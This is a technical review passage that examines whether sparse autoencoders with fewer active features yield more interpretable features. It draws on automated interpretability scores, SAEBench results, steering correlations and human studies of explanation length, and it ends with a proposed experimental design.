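The GPT-2 example is a calculation from one SAE's published width and active-feature count, not an experiment. No published study appears to have trained SAEs of many widths on a language model to the same error, selected the one with the shortest description, and checked whether its features were clearer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the right measure of simplicity for interpretability an open question.

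The theory of Peng and colleagues provides some indirect support. They assume that activations are exact sums of a few concepts from a fixed list, that the concepts' directions are distinct enough to tell apart, and that concepts occur in every combination. They prove that no dictionary meeting the same condition on directions can describe all the activations with a lower maximum count than the true one. A smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many features on some inputs. If we put these maximum counts into the bound, with 7 bits per strength, a smaller dictionary of width *m* could have a shorter code only if the true one had more than 128m² features. Under these assumptions, the shortest exact code nearly always comes from the true concepts. (Peng and colleagues use "description length" to mean the maximum count, not the number of bits.) The assumption about combinations is weak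 because real concepts often occur together, and mixed features save the most when they do.

Experiments by Peng and colleagues suggest a different remedy for feature splitting, which is to let more features be active at once. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. In one case, a feature for the prefix "a" became less accurate as the dictionary widened and features for "ab", "ap" and "as" took over parts of it, but it recovered at the largest widths. The larger SAEs also had higher limits on the number of active features, up to 128 instead of 32. When the smaller SAEs were given the same limit as the largest, the dip in accuracy disappeared. The low limit may therefore have caused most of the splitting, rather than the width.

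Greater width did little damage to most features in these models. About 70% of the feature directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE. This weakens the case for using description length to restrict width, at least when the number of active features can also rise. Raising the limit on active features from 32 to 128 at a fixed width quadruples the bound on description length, but it also lowers the reconstruction error. Because this measure is meant for comparing SAEs with equal error, it is unknown whether it would favour the dictionary with the intact "a" feature.

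## Checking the count against automated interpretability scores

Unlike the active count and description length, automated interpretability scores depend on what a feature responds to. They apply this reference's test of understanding, with language models in place of readers. If a low count makes features clearer, SAEs with lower counts should score higher, and they often do. But part of this advantage may come from the scoring procedure, and features that mix concepts can still get excellent scores.

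### Describing a feature and predicting where it fires

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, use a typical procedure:

1. Choose 1,000 features that aren't dead, and run the SAE on 2 million tokens of text to find passages that activate each one.
2. Show a language model the passages with the strongest activations, plus some drawn with probability proportional to activation, with the activating tokens marked. The model writes a short description of the feature.
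3. Shuffle 14 unmarked passages. Two are among the strongest, two come from a draw weighted by activation, and ten are random. A judge, also a language model, reads the description and predicts which passages activate the feature.
4. Grade the feature by the share of correct predictions, and average the grades over all the features.

This kind of test is called detection. Two other kinds differ in what the judge has to predict.

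| Test | What the judge sees besides the description | What the judge predicts | Usual grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A passage | How strongly the feature is active on each token | Correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | Several passages | Which passages activate the feature | Share of correct answers |
| Fuzzing | Passages with some tokens marked | Whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature | Share of correct answers |

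Suppose a feature fires on city names and the passage is "The train to Lima was late." In simulation, a good judge predicts a high activation on "Lima" and zero elsewhere. In detection, it only has to answer yes. In fuzzing, it should answer yes if "Lima" is marked and no if "train" is. If the description wrongly said "travel", the judge could still pass the detection test, but in fuzzing the description would give it no basis for choosing "Lima" over "train". The correlations Cunningham and colleagues reported for their legal and letter-W features came from simulation.

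Scores from different tests aren't comparable, even when both are shares of correct answers. The SAEBench test uses 4 active passages and 10 random ones. If none of the random passages activates the feature, a judge that labels every passage silent gets 10 of 14 right, or 71%. On a test with 10 active and 10 silent passages, the same judge gets 50%. A judge that recognizes half of the active passages and never labels a silent one active gets 86% on the first test and 75% on the second.

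### Scores at different counts

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000 to 65,000 features, of which 20 to 1,000 were active on average. SAEs with lower counts of active features often got higher detection scores, but SAEs with other counts did better on other tests in the benchmark.

| Test | What it measures | Counts that tend to do best |
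|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Whether descriptions predict activation | Low |
| Reconstruction | How well the language model still predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction | High |
| Absorption | How much first-letter information sits in features other than the main ones for that letter | High |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single feature can identify a known concept, such as the language of a text | Moderate |
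| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off a few features removes an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions | Moderate |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off the features for one class leaves classifiers for other classes intact | Above 400 |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit can move Paris to Japan in the model's answers while its language stays French | Above 400 |

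Karvonen and colleagues recommend counts of 50 to 150 as a compromise. The best count can depend on small details of a test. Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both switch features off and measure the effect on classifiers, but SAEs with counts above 400 did best only on the second. On sparse probing, moderate counts often did well, but the best results came from ReLU SAEs with counts above 200. Because scores on so many tests correlate with the count, Karvonen and colleagues advise comparing SAE designs at several counts. Otherwise a design may look better only because its SAEs had a favorable count.

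Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, also found lower scores at higher counts in their baseline, a TopK SAE for the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Its features averaged above 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5 with 48 active features, and about 3.7 with 72. But their design, RouteSAE, stayed above 4.4 at every count they tried. RouteSAE chooses which layer of the language model to read for each token, while the baseline always reads the same layer. Even a version that chose the layer at random scored higher than the baseline, so drawing on several layers seems to have mattered more than the count.

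These ratings are weaker evidence than detection scores because they involve no prediction. GPT-4o rated how interpretable each feature seemed from passages that activate it. The ratings also cover only 100 features per SAE, drawn from those that exceeded an activation of 15 in at least four passages. Raising that threshold raised the ratings, so the results partly depend on which features the researchers kept. Shi and colleagues call the ratings indicative rather than definitive.

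A change in training can almost remove the effect of the count on detection scores. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with 65,536 features trained on Gemma-2-2B. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs tended to get lower detection scores with 128 active features than with 32. The paper's alternative, HierarchicalTopK, is trained to minimize the average error of reconstructing each activation from its strongest feature, its strongest two, and so on up to 128. Its detection score was almost the same at 128 as at 32.

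That comparison uses a single SAE, with the same feature directions at both counts. Going from 32 to 128 only adds weaker activations to each code. The stable score shows that a dictionary's features can be about as easy for a language model to describe with 128 active as with 32. It doesn't show that the additional activations are easy to interpret, because detection tests rarely sample them.

### A language model with sparse neurons

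In these studies, the count and the trained dictionary change together, while the language model stays the same. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) instead built sparsity into the language model itself, training small five-layer models on simple children's stories. In each layer of their main model, only the eight strongest of 8,192 neurons stay active for each token. These neurons serve as the features, so no SAE is needed.

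They scored 100 neurons from each model by detection, with ten active and ten silent passages per neuron, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Dense, same accuracy at predicting text | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |

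The comparison at equal width is strong evidence that limiting the number of active units can make them clearer. Both models have the same number of neurons and the same training data, and differ only in the limit. But Korznikov and colleagues report a score for only one limit, eight active neurons. The gap of 0.2 between that model and the one with no limit doesn't show whether eight is better than 16 or 64. They trained and released models with those limits too, so other researchers can check.

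The sparse model also provides a rare test of SAEs on language, because its true units are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of one layer, with the correct width (8,192) and the correct count (8). For each neuron, they found the SAE feature whose direction was closest to the vector that the neuron adds to the layer's output. The average cosine similarity was 0.465. A transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709 with the same width and count. Even with the correct count, the SAE found directions far from the ones the model used.

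### Similar counts, different scores

The encoder can matter more than the number of active features. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an ordinary SAE encoder can't recover every sparse code, even when each code has a unique solution.

The colour example from the first section shows why. Each colour made from at most two of the three ingredients has its own pair of numbers. To measure red correctly in mixtures with green or with blue, the encoder's weights for red must give zero for both green's direction and blue's. But the three directions add up to zero, so those weights also give zero for red. An encoder with an extra layer can avoid this problem by using different weights depending on which ingredients are present.

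O'Neill and colleagues compared three ways of computing the code, each with 16,896 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small. One of them, sparse coding, searches for a good code for each input instead of computing it in one pass. A judge predicted which passages activated each of 500 features, and the researchers scored the predictions by F1.

| Way of computing the code | Active count | Median F1 score |
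|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE encoder | 36 | about 0.6 |
| Encoder with an additional layer | 31 | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | about 19 | about 0.6 |

The first two rows differ slightly in count but greatly in score. The count nearly halves from the first row to the third, yet the score hardly changes. The sparse coding result is the least certain, because none of its activations was exactly zero and the count depends on ignoring those below 0.00001. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they trained it poorly, and they don't know why the additional layer helped so much.

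The lower scores are also less impressive than they look. If half the test passages activate a feature, a judge that always answers yes gets an F1 score of 0.67, slightly above the median for the ordinary SAE.

Changing the objective can have a similar effect, as in the experiments by Jacquier and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues.

### High scores from untrained networks

An interpretability score should be lower when there is nothing to interpret. Researchers have tested this by training SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing about language. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that average scores in several settings were similar to those for trained models.

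One plausible explanation is that an untrained transformer still receives real text. The word "Paris" enters it as the same list of numbers each time, and later layers transform this list in a fixed but random way. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for "Paris", and a judge given the description "the word Paris" will predict the feature's activations well. The description is correct and the feature is understandable by this reference's definition, but the feature reflects regularities in the text rather than anything the network has learned.

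A second control randomizes parts of the SAE instead of the language model. If features with partly random weights score well, a high score isn't evidence that training found the right features. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite both controls as challenges to apparent interpretability. The controls matter most for the claim that a low count recovers the concepts a network uses, because a high score supports that claim only if it exceeds the score for a random baseline with the same count.

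### Descriptions that are too broad

Detection tests with random passages also penalize overly broad descriptions too little. Suppose a feature fires only on "Paris" and its description is "cities". A judge uses that description to predict whether the feature fires on each of 14 passages, four where it does and ten random ones where it doesn't. The judge correctly picks out the four active passages. If one of the random passages mentions Lima, the judge wrongly picks that one too, but still gets 13 of 14 right, or 93%. If all ten silent passages were about other cities, it would get only 4 of 14 right.

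Using passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature therefore gives a much better test of specificity, which is how well a description excludes text the feature doesn't respond to. Another test, called descriptive collision, checks whether a description fits unrelated features as well as its own.

Lamsiyah and colleagues rank the evidence for a feature's description. A label based only on selected activating passages is weak evidence, and the ratings from Shi and colleagues are of this kind. Correct predictions on unseen active and silent passages are moderate evidence, which is what most detection scores provide. Stronger evidence requires passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, counterexamples, and a description that distinguishes the feature from its neighbours.

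### Features that miss cases

A description can also name the right concept even though the feature detects that concept only some of the time. The active passages in a detection test all come from text where the feature fired. If a feature for cities fires on Paris, Tokyo and Cairo but never on Lima, "Lima" can appear only in the random passages, so the test usually won't include it.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test for such gaps directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to those that activate it. To measure it, they collect 15 activating passages and have a language model write 10 new ones like them. The sensitivity score is the share of the new passages that activate the feature. The language model isn't given a description of the feature, so a poor description can't lower the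 score.

Tian and colleagues applied this method to an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features and an average count of 107 active features. Of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) failed to activate on at least half of the relevant new passages, and 23 failed to activate on at least four fifths. In a blind check, people rated most of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples.

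The 6% may not be typical of the whole dictionary. Tian and colleagues excluded features that were too rare to provide 15 examples and features that stopped firing on shortened passages. These exclusions removed 79% of features in SAEs of this width, and the remaining features may be simpler than average.

Sensitivity was higher in SAEs with more active features. This held for JumpReLU SAEs with counts from 20 to 200 and generally for the SAEBench collection, though the results there were noisier. In the JumpReLU SAEs, it also held among features with similar firing frequencies. Lowering the count therefore tends to raise detection scores while making features miss more cases. The same kind of error appeared at low counts in the first-letter experiments, described in the section on distorted features.

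Width also has opposite effects on detection scores and sensitivity. Detection scores rose with width for every design in SAEBench. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with width in all seven SAEBench designs that Tian and colleagues tested, including Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested dictionaries reduce absorption.

### A benchmark that includes the count in its score

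Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, avoid the judge altogether. They use 5,000 pairs of short stories in which both stories have the same subject but describe it in contrasting ways. For each story, they average every feature's activation over all tokens. A contrast score measures the largest difference in any feature's average between the two stories. An independence score measures the largest departure of any feature's total for the pair from its usual value across the dataset. The final score is

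contrast + independence − 0.25 × sparsity

Here a higher "sparsity" means more active features.

Gulko and colleagues find that SAEs with fewer active features score higher, and that their ranking of SAEs agrees well with SAEBench's. The first result is partly circular because their scoring formula subtracts the number of active features. The agreement with SAEBench is also partly circular because they tried several weights for the sparsity term and kept 0.25, which gave the best agreement.

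| Formula | Rank correlation with SAEBench | Pairs of SAEs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast + independence | 0.554 | 70.1% |
| The same, minus 1 × sparsity | 0.683 | 75.5% |
| The same, minus 0.25 × sparsity | 0.708 | 77.3% |

The first row is the fairest measure of agreement between the two benchmarks because it doesn't use the count. In the other rows, subtracting the count helps to predict SAEBench scores, which confirms that those scores are related to the count. But CE-Bench is not independent evidence that low counts make features interpretable.

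### Why features that mix concepts can score well

The absorbed dictionary from an earlier section contains a feature that fires only on the word "short" but whose direction also includes "starts with S". A judge given the description "the word short" predicts this feature's activations perfectly. The "starts with S" component doesn't affect the score because detection depends only on where a feature fires, and the direction determines only what the feature adds to the reconstruction.

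A feature can also fire on two unrelated concepts and lose very little of its score. Suppose it activates with a strength of 10 on 100 passages about French poetry, and with a strength of 1 on 100 passages about tax law. Half of the passages that activate it are about tax law, but none of these is among the strongest. A draw weighted by activation picks a tax law passage only 9% of the time, because those passages account for 100 of the 1,100 units of total activation. In the SAEBench test, two of the 14 passages come from such a draw, so the tax law passages would lower the score of a judge given the description "French poetry" by only about 0.01 on average.

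These examples show that the score can miss mixing, but not that mixing is why real SAEs with low counts score high. The SAEBench results come closer to showing this because they cover several tests of the same SAEs. SAEs with lower counts had higher detection scores, but also more absorption and worse results on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation, which both test whether an SAE separates concepts. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a low count forces an SAE to fit several concepts into fewer active features. The experiments with 50 artificial concepts demonstrated this in a toy model, but it remains a conjecture for language models.

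Low counts may also raise detection scores by making features rarer. In an SAE with 65,536 features, the average feature fires on about one token in 3,300 with a count of 20, and one in 102 with a count of 640. If activations were scattered at random, a feature of average frequency would fire in about 4% of 128-token passages in the first SAE and 71% in the second. The second SAE's random passages would then contain many activations the judge didn't expect, even if both SAEs had equally clear features. Real activations cluster, so these percentages are only rough. Comparing detection scores among features with similar frequencies, as Tian and colleagues did for sensitivity, would show how much of the trend comes from rarity.

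### Whether high scores predict better steering

Steering means adding a feature's direction to a language model's activations to change what the model writes. Its effect depends on that direction, which detection doesn't use, so steering is a useful check on the scores. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares the scores with steering across 90 SAEs. These cover three language models, five SAE designs and six average counts of active features, from about 50 to 820, and each SAE has about 16,000 features in total.

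For each SAE, the researchers took 100 features with descriptions and steered the model with each feature while it followed ordinary instructions. A judge then graded the output from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the grades:

steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

This average is zero if any of the grades is zero, so forcing the word "cake" into every sentence doesn't earn a high score if the text becomes unreadable.

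Across all 90 SAEs, Kendall's rank correlation between detection score and steering score was 0.298. Without ties, this correlation equals the share of SAE pairs that both scores rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The SAE with the higher detection score therefore also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The relation was strongest at the lowest count.

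| Average count | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

Only the correlation at a count of 50 is statistically significant. Each row has 15 SAEs, one for each combination of design and language model, so differences between the language models could explain some of the pattern. If the pattern is real, a high detection score is more useful for choosing among SAEs with low counts than among those with high counts.

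Most features steered poorly, with average steering scores for the three language models between 0.13 and 0.18 out of 2. The researchers therefore looked for features that change the model's confidence in its most likely next token when amplified. Keeping only these features raised the averages to between 0.28 and 0.40, but the correlation between detection and steering scores fell to 0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.22). The correlation may have fallen partly because the researchers tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which adds some luck to the steering scores.

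## Checking the count against what people understand

Automated interpretability scores use language models in place of human readers, so they are only as good as the models' agreement with those readers. A low count could help readers by making each feature clearer or by keeping the list of features short enough to use. No published study appears to have had people read SAE codes that differ only in the number of active features, so the evidence comes from studies of single features and from experiments on other kinds of explanation.

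### Finding the passage that doesn't belong

Most tests start with a written description of the feature, so a low score can mean either that the feature is unclear or only that its meaning is hard to put into words. The test in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses no description. A reader sees five short passages and has to pick the intruder, which activates other features but not the one being tested. The other four passages activate that feature. Highlighting marks the activating tokens in those four and random tokens in the intruder. Random guessing is right one time in five.

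The test covered 56 features from SAEs for the small language model SmolLM2 135M. Paulo and Belrose served as the human readers and typically answered 10 to 20 questions per feature. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the feature's strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30%, which is close to guessing, for one in seven.

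The language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 was also given the intruder test, and its accuracy on each feature correlated with human accuracy at 0.84, though it usually scored a little lower than people did. Detection scores, which supply most of the evidence about the count, correlated with human accuracy at only 0.50, and fuzzing scores at 0.69. So when SAEs with lower counts get higher detection scores, people may not find their features clearer to the same degree.

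The agreement between human readers is harder to judge. On a separate set of 40 features, the two readers' scores had a correlation of 0.87, but each reader answered only three to five questions per feature. With so few questions, chance variation would limit the correlation to roughly 0.5 if the readers had answered different questions. They probably answered the same ones, in which case the correlation partly reflects which questions were easy.

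The test can also miss features that mix concepts, because all four activating passages come from the same tenth of the feature's activations, ranked by strength. For the feature in the previous section that fires strongly on French poetry and weakly on tax law, each tenth would contain only poetry or only tax law, so the intruder would always stand out. Paulo and Belrose also tried a version in which all five passages activate the feature but one comes from a different tenth. People didn't take this version, but the language model Llama 3.1 70B picked the odd one out 51% of the time when four passages came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest. Passages that activate a feature weakly therefore often look different from those that activate it strongly, either because the feature mixes concepts or because its concept comes in degrees.

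All the SAEs had a count of 32, so the study can't show whether a different count would have made the features clearer. However, accuracy was up to 20 points lower for a feature's weakest activations than for its strongest. If a higher count mostly adds weak activations, it adds the ones that people find hardest to interpret.

### Why 97% agreement can go with a correlation of 0.74

In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report agreement that looks much stronger. Three annotators recruited at a university did the whole automated test by hand. For each of 30 features, they read 15 activating passages, wrote a description, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. On average, 97.3% of each annotator's 450 predictions matched those of the model judge, GPT-5-mini. But the correlation between the annotators' scores and the judge's scores was only 0.74.

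The match rate compares single predictions, while the correlation compares the scores of whole features, and these scores hardly vary. For the two SAE designs in the study, the judge's average score was about 0.92, or roughly 14 correct predictions out of 15. A match rate of 97.3% leaves about 12 disagreements in 450 predictions. In each of them either the annotator or the judge is right, so their scores for that feature move apart by 1/15, or 0.067. When two sets of scores have the same standard deviation *s*,

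correlation = 1 − (variance of the differences) / 2s²

Suppose *s* is 0.06, a little less than one prediction in 15, and the 12 disagreements affect 12 different features, half in each direction. The variance of the differences is then 12/30 × 0.067², or about 0.0018, which gives a correlation of 0.75. A few disagreements can reorder features whose scores are nearly equal. Consistent with this, two of the annotators matched the judge on 97.8% and 97.6% of predictions, but their correlations with it were 0.74 and 0.86.

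Easy passages also raise the match rate. The paper prints a sample task for a feature that fires on words for round shapes. Five of its 15 passages mention such a shape, and most of the others have nothing to do with shapes. Two judges who each said yes to a random third of the passages would agree on 56% of them. The 97% agreement is far higher, but it mostly shows that people and the model can both recognize obvious cases.

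Jin and colleagues took their features from SAEs with different counts, but they report the results together. The main experiments list four count settings, from 60 to 120, while the appendix mentions five. Thirty features across five settings is about six per setting, far too few to detect anything but an enormous effect of the count.

### Ratings, outside readers and images

Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of 100 RouteSAE features with human ratings. People and GPT-4o put nearly the same share of features into each of three categories (low-level, high-level and undiscernible), and most of their scores on the five-point scale differed by less than 2. Both results are possible without agreement about individual features. The shares could match because disagreements cancelled out. If both had given every feature a 4 or a 5 at random, their scores would never have differed by more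 than 1, but the correlation would have been zero. This concern is realistic because GPT-4o's average for RouteSAE was above 4.4. The comparison also covers only RouteSAE features and doesn't separate them by count.

The five raters in the JumpReLU study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared designs rather than counts of active features, so their ratings don't show whether a lower count would have improved interpretability.

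Researchers who rate features from their own SAEs may also see what they hope to see. To reduce this bias, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) recruited 16 students without special knowledge of mechanistic interpretability. Each student spent about two hours looking at images that activate features and answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each feature was interpretable. Outside raters make such answers more credible, but a rater can call a feature interpretable and still predict its activations badly.

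Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked people for predictions in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They adapted the simulation test to images by dividing each image into 16 patches and having a language model caption each one. A second language model described a feature from the captions and then predicted how strongly each patch would activate it. Sixteen people did a similar task with the images themselves, for one feature that fires on branches and another that fires on water.

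After removing six images in which the feature wasn't active, Chiaburu and colleagues compared the human and model scores on the remaining 14. The correlation was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be anywhere from weak to strong. The model also predicted better than the average person, scoring 0.66 on branches and 0.88 on water, while people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Most participants had named the right concept, so their difficulty lay in predicting how strongly each patch would activate the feature.

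Both features came from SAEs of the same design, and two features couldn't have revealed an effect of the count anyway. The automated scores cover more ground. Chiaburu and colleagues trained three designs on three image models and three datasets. Averaging their results over the nine combinations gives:

| SAE design | Share of features active | Mean automated score |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | about 50% | 0.26 |
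| TopK | about 20% | 0.08 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35 |

The sparsest design has the highest score, but the one with the middle count has by far the lowest. Since the design changes along with the count, the table can't show whether the design or the count causes the differences in score. Chiaburu and colleagues found no strong correlation between the automated score and any standard measure, including the share of active features.

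### Models with two inputs or eight

Experiments on other kinds of explanation have varied the number of parts. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments, with 3,800 participants in total. People estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model that adds up weighted inputs. They saw a model with either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, with the weights either shown or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and, in nearly all cases, the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

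People who saw two inputs with their weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw eight inputs with their weights were the worst, behind even the people who saw no weights, so a long explanation can evidently be less useful than none.

The advantage of the short explanation didn't extend to decisions. People followed the model's predictions no more closely when it had two visible inputs than when it had eight hidden ones. In the first experiment, they reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the simple model on a five-point scale, but this didn't change the prices they gave.

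Showing the weights even made one kind of mistake harder to correct. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't. The difference disappeared in the third, where people wrote down their own price before they saw the model. In the fourth, it largely disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. The number of inputs seemed to have little effect on whether people caught the mistake.

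### What makes an explanation slow to use

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared different ways of making an explanation longer. Participants used lists of if-then rules to work out which foods or medicines suited an imaginary alien, which kept them from relying on what they already knew. The lists varied in the number of rules, the number of terms in each rule's outcome, how often a condition appeared, and the number of newly defined concepts, such as a name for a certain combination of weather and mood.

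| Change to the explanation | Extra time, foods | Extra time, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more term in each outcome | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more new concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| One more appearance of each condition | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

Adding one new concept slowed people as much as adding five or six rules. Only new concepts had a statistically significant effect in both settings. Extra rules and extra terms had significant effects in one, though the paper's text and table differ on which. Repeating conditions had no significant effect on time. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out each new concept every time instead of using a name defined elsewhere.

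None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. That may be because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed, so people took longer instead of making more mistakes. The analysis also covers only 367 of the 900 people recruited, mainly because many of the others failed the practice questions. Less able or less patient readers might have become less accurate as well as slower. An earlier version of the work, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), also found that readers were slower and less satisfied, with little change in accuracy.

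### Eight, sixteen or thirty-two concepts

The closest experiment to a test of the active count comes from image classification. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied explanations that score each type of scene by adding up weighted concepts. For example, a bed raises the score for "bedroom" and a coffee table lowers it. The 125 participants were split into four groups. Three groups saw an image with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which were present. As they marked them, the screen updated the scores of four possible scenes. They then guessed which scene the model had chosen. The fourth group saw example images of each scene instead of concepts.

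| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognized, of those present | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | not applicable | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column gives the accuracy of choosing whichever scene scored highest on the concepts they had marked.

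With longer lists, people took more time and missed more of what was in the image. They also spent less time on each concept, 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with eight. They may have missed concepts because they rushed, or because a longer list has to include concepts that are less important and perhaps harder to spot.

People's predictions hardly changed with the length of the list. But with about 30 people per group and standard deviations above 20 points, the experiment couldn't have detected a difference of a few points. The screen also did the arithmetic for participants, and a reader who had to combine 32 weighted concepts mentally would probably do worse.

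Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. This limit comes mostly from a second task, in which people chose among explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts after seeing how many of the model's predictions each one accounted for. About 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Nobody did the recognition task with 64 concepts, so the results don't show that performance collapses beyond 32. Some participants chose 32 because it was the most accurate option they were willing to read, so they were trading accuracy against effort rather than reaching the limit of what they could understand.

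### When people prefer the longer explanation

A short explanation can be easy to apply without being convincing. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) illustrates this with elephants. "An animal with a trunk is an elephant" is enough to pick out elephants, but it leaves out that they are large, heavy and grey, with tusks and big ears. A longer rule that includes these traits gives a much better idea of what an elephant is.

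The evidence the paper reviews shows a similar split. In tests of how well people could apply a model, they were slower, less accurate and less confident with larger models. But when researchers asked which model was more understandable or plausible, people sometimes chose the larger one. In one case, medical experts found rules more plausible after researchers added patient characteristics that the original rules didn't need.

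The same issue arises with SAE codes. Absorption shortens the code for the word "short" by dropping the separate feature for words that start with S, so preferring short explanations would favour the less informative code.

### From rules and apartments to SAE codes

These experiments support the idea that shorter lists are easier to use, mainly because they save time. Applying the results to SAEs requires some caution because the longest list had 32 concepts, while Karvonen and colleagues recommend SAEs with 50 to 150 active features. At the 32-concept group's pace of 1.4 seconds per concept, a reader would need about 2 minutes and 20 seconds to go through 100 features for a single token.

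SAE features would probably take longer than that, because bathrooms, beds and sofas are familiar, whereas an SAE feature is a new concept that the reader has to learn from a description. In this respect, SAE features resemble the newly defined concepts that slowed down participants in Lage and colleagues' study, rather than the extra rules. A code with 20 unfamiliar features could therefore take longer to read than one with 40 features whose meanings are obvious. Features that recur from token to token should become quicker to read, so a count of active features on one token may overstate the work of reading a whole passage.

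The descriptions of SAE features are also sometimes wrong, whereas people in the experiments saw exact definitions or familiar words. If each description is correct 90% of the time, a code with 10 features has one wrong description on average, and a code with 50 has five. Readers of long codes would need to notice more errors, and the apartment experiments suggest that a crowded display makes errors harder to notice.

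In practice, people may never read a whole code. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEfarer, a tool that lists a classifier's SAE features in a table that users can rank and filter. In two-hour sessions, participants used it to look for features connected with the classifier's predictions and mistakes. Users who work this way choose how many features to look at, and that number may have little to do with how many are active on each input. It matters more that the top-ranked features are clear.

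### A study that would test the count directly

A direct test needs SAEs that differ in their count and in as little else as possible. They should share a language model, layer, training text, design and width. Average counts of 25, 50, 100 and 200 would cover most of the range in dispute. Researchers should train three SAEs at each count from different random starting points, or they might mistake a quirk of one training run for an effect of the count.

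Reconstruction error is harder to hold constant, because at a fixed width a lower count usually means a higher error. Training the high-count SAEs for less time would equalize the errors but leave their features unfinished. Researchers could instead restrict the test to tokens that all the SAEs reconstruct about equally well. Those would tend to be tokens that a few active features can reconstruct well, so the study should repeat the test on a random sample of tokens and report both results.

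One task would measure whether people understand single features. The readers shouldn't be the people who trained the SAEs, and they shouldn't know which SAE a feature comes from. Each reader would see ten passages that activate the feature, drawn from its whole range of strengths, and then predict whether it is active in 20 new ones:

| New passages | Number | What they would reveal |
|---|---|---|
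| Active, from the whole range of strengths | 8 | Whether weak activations have the same meaning as strong ones |
| Written to resemble the active ones, whether or not the feature fires | 6 | Gaps in what the feature responds to |
| Silent, but on a related subject | 4 | Whether the reader's idea of the feature is too broad |
| Silent and random | 2 | Whether the reader is paying attention |

Features should have similar firing frequencies at every count, because rare features make the silent passages easier. The score should give equal weight to active and silent passages, so that always answering no earns only 50%.

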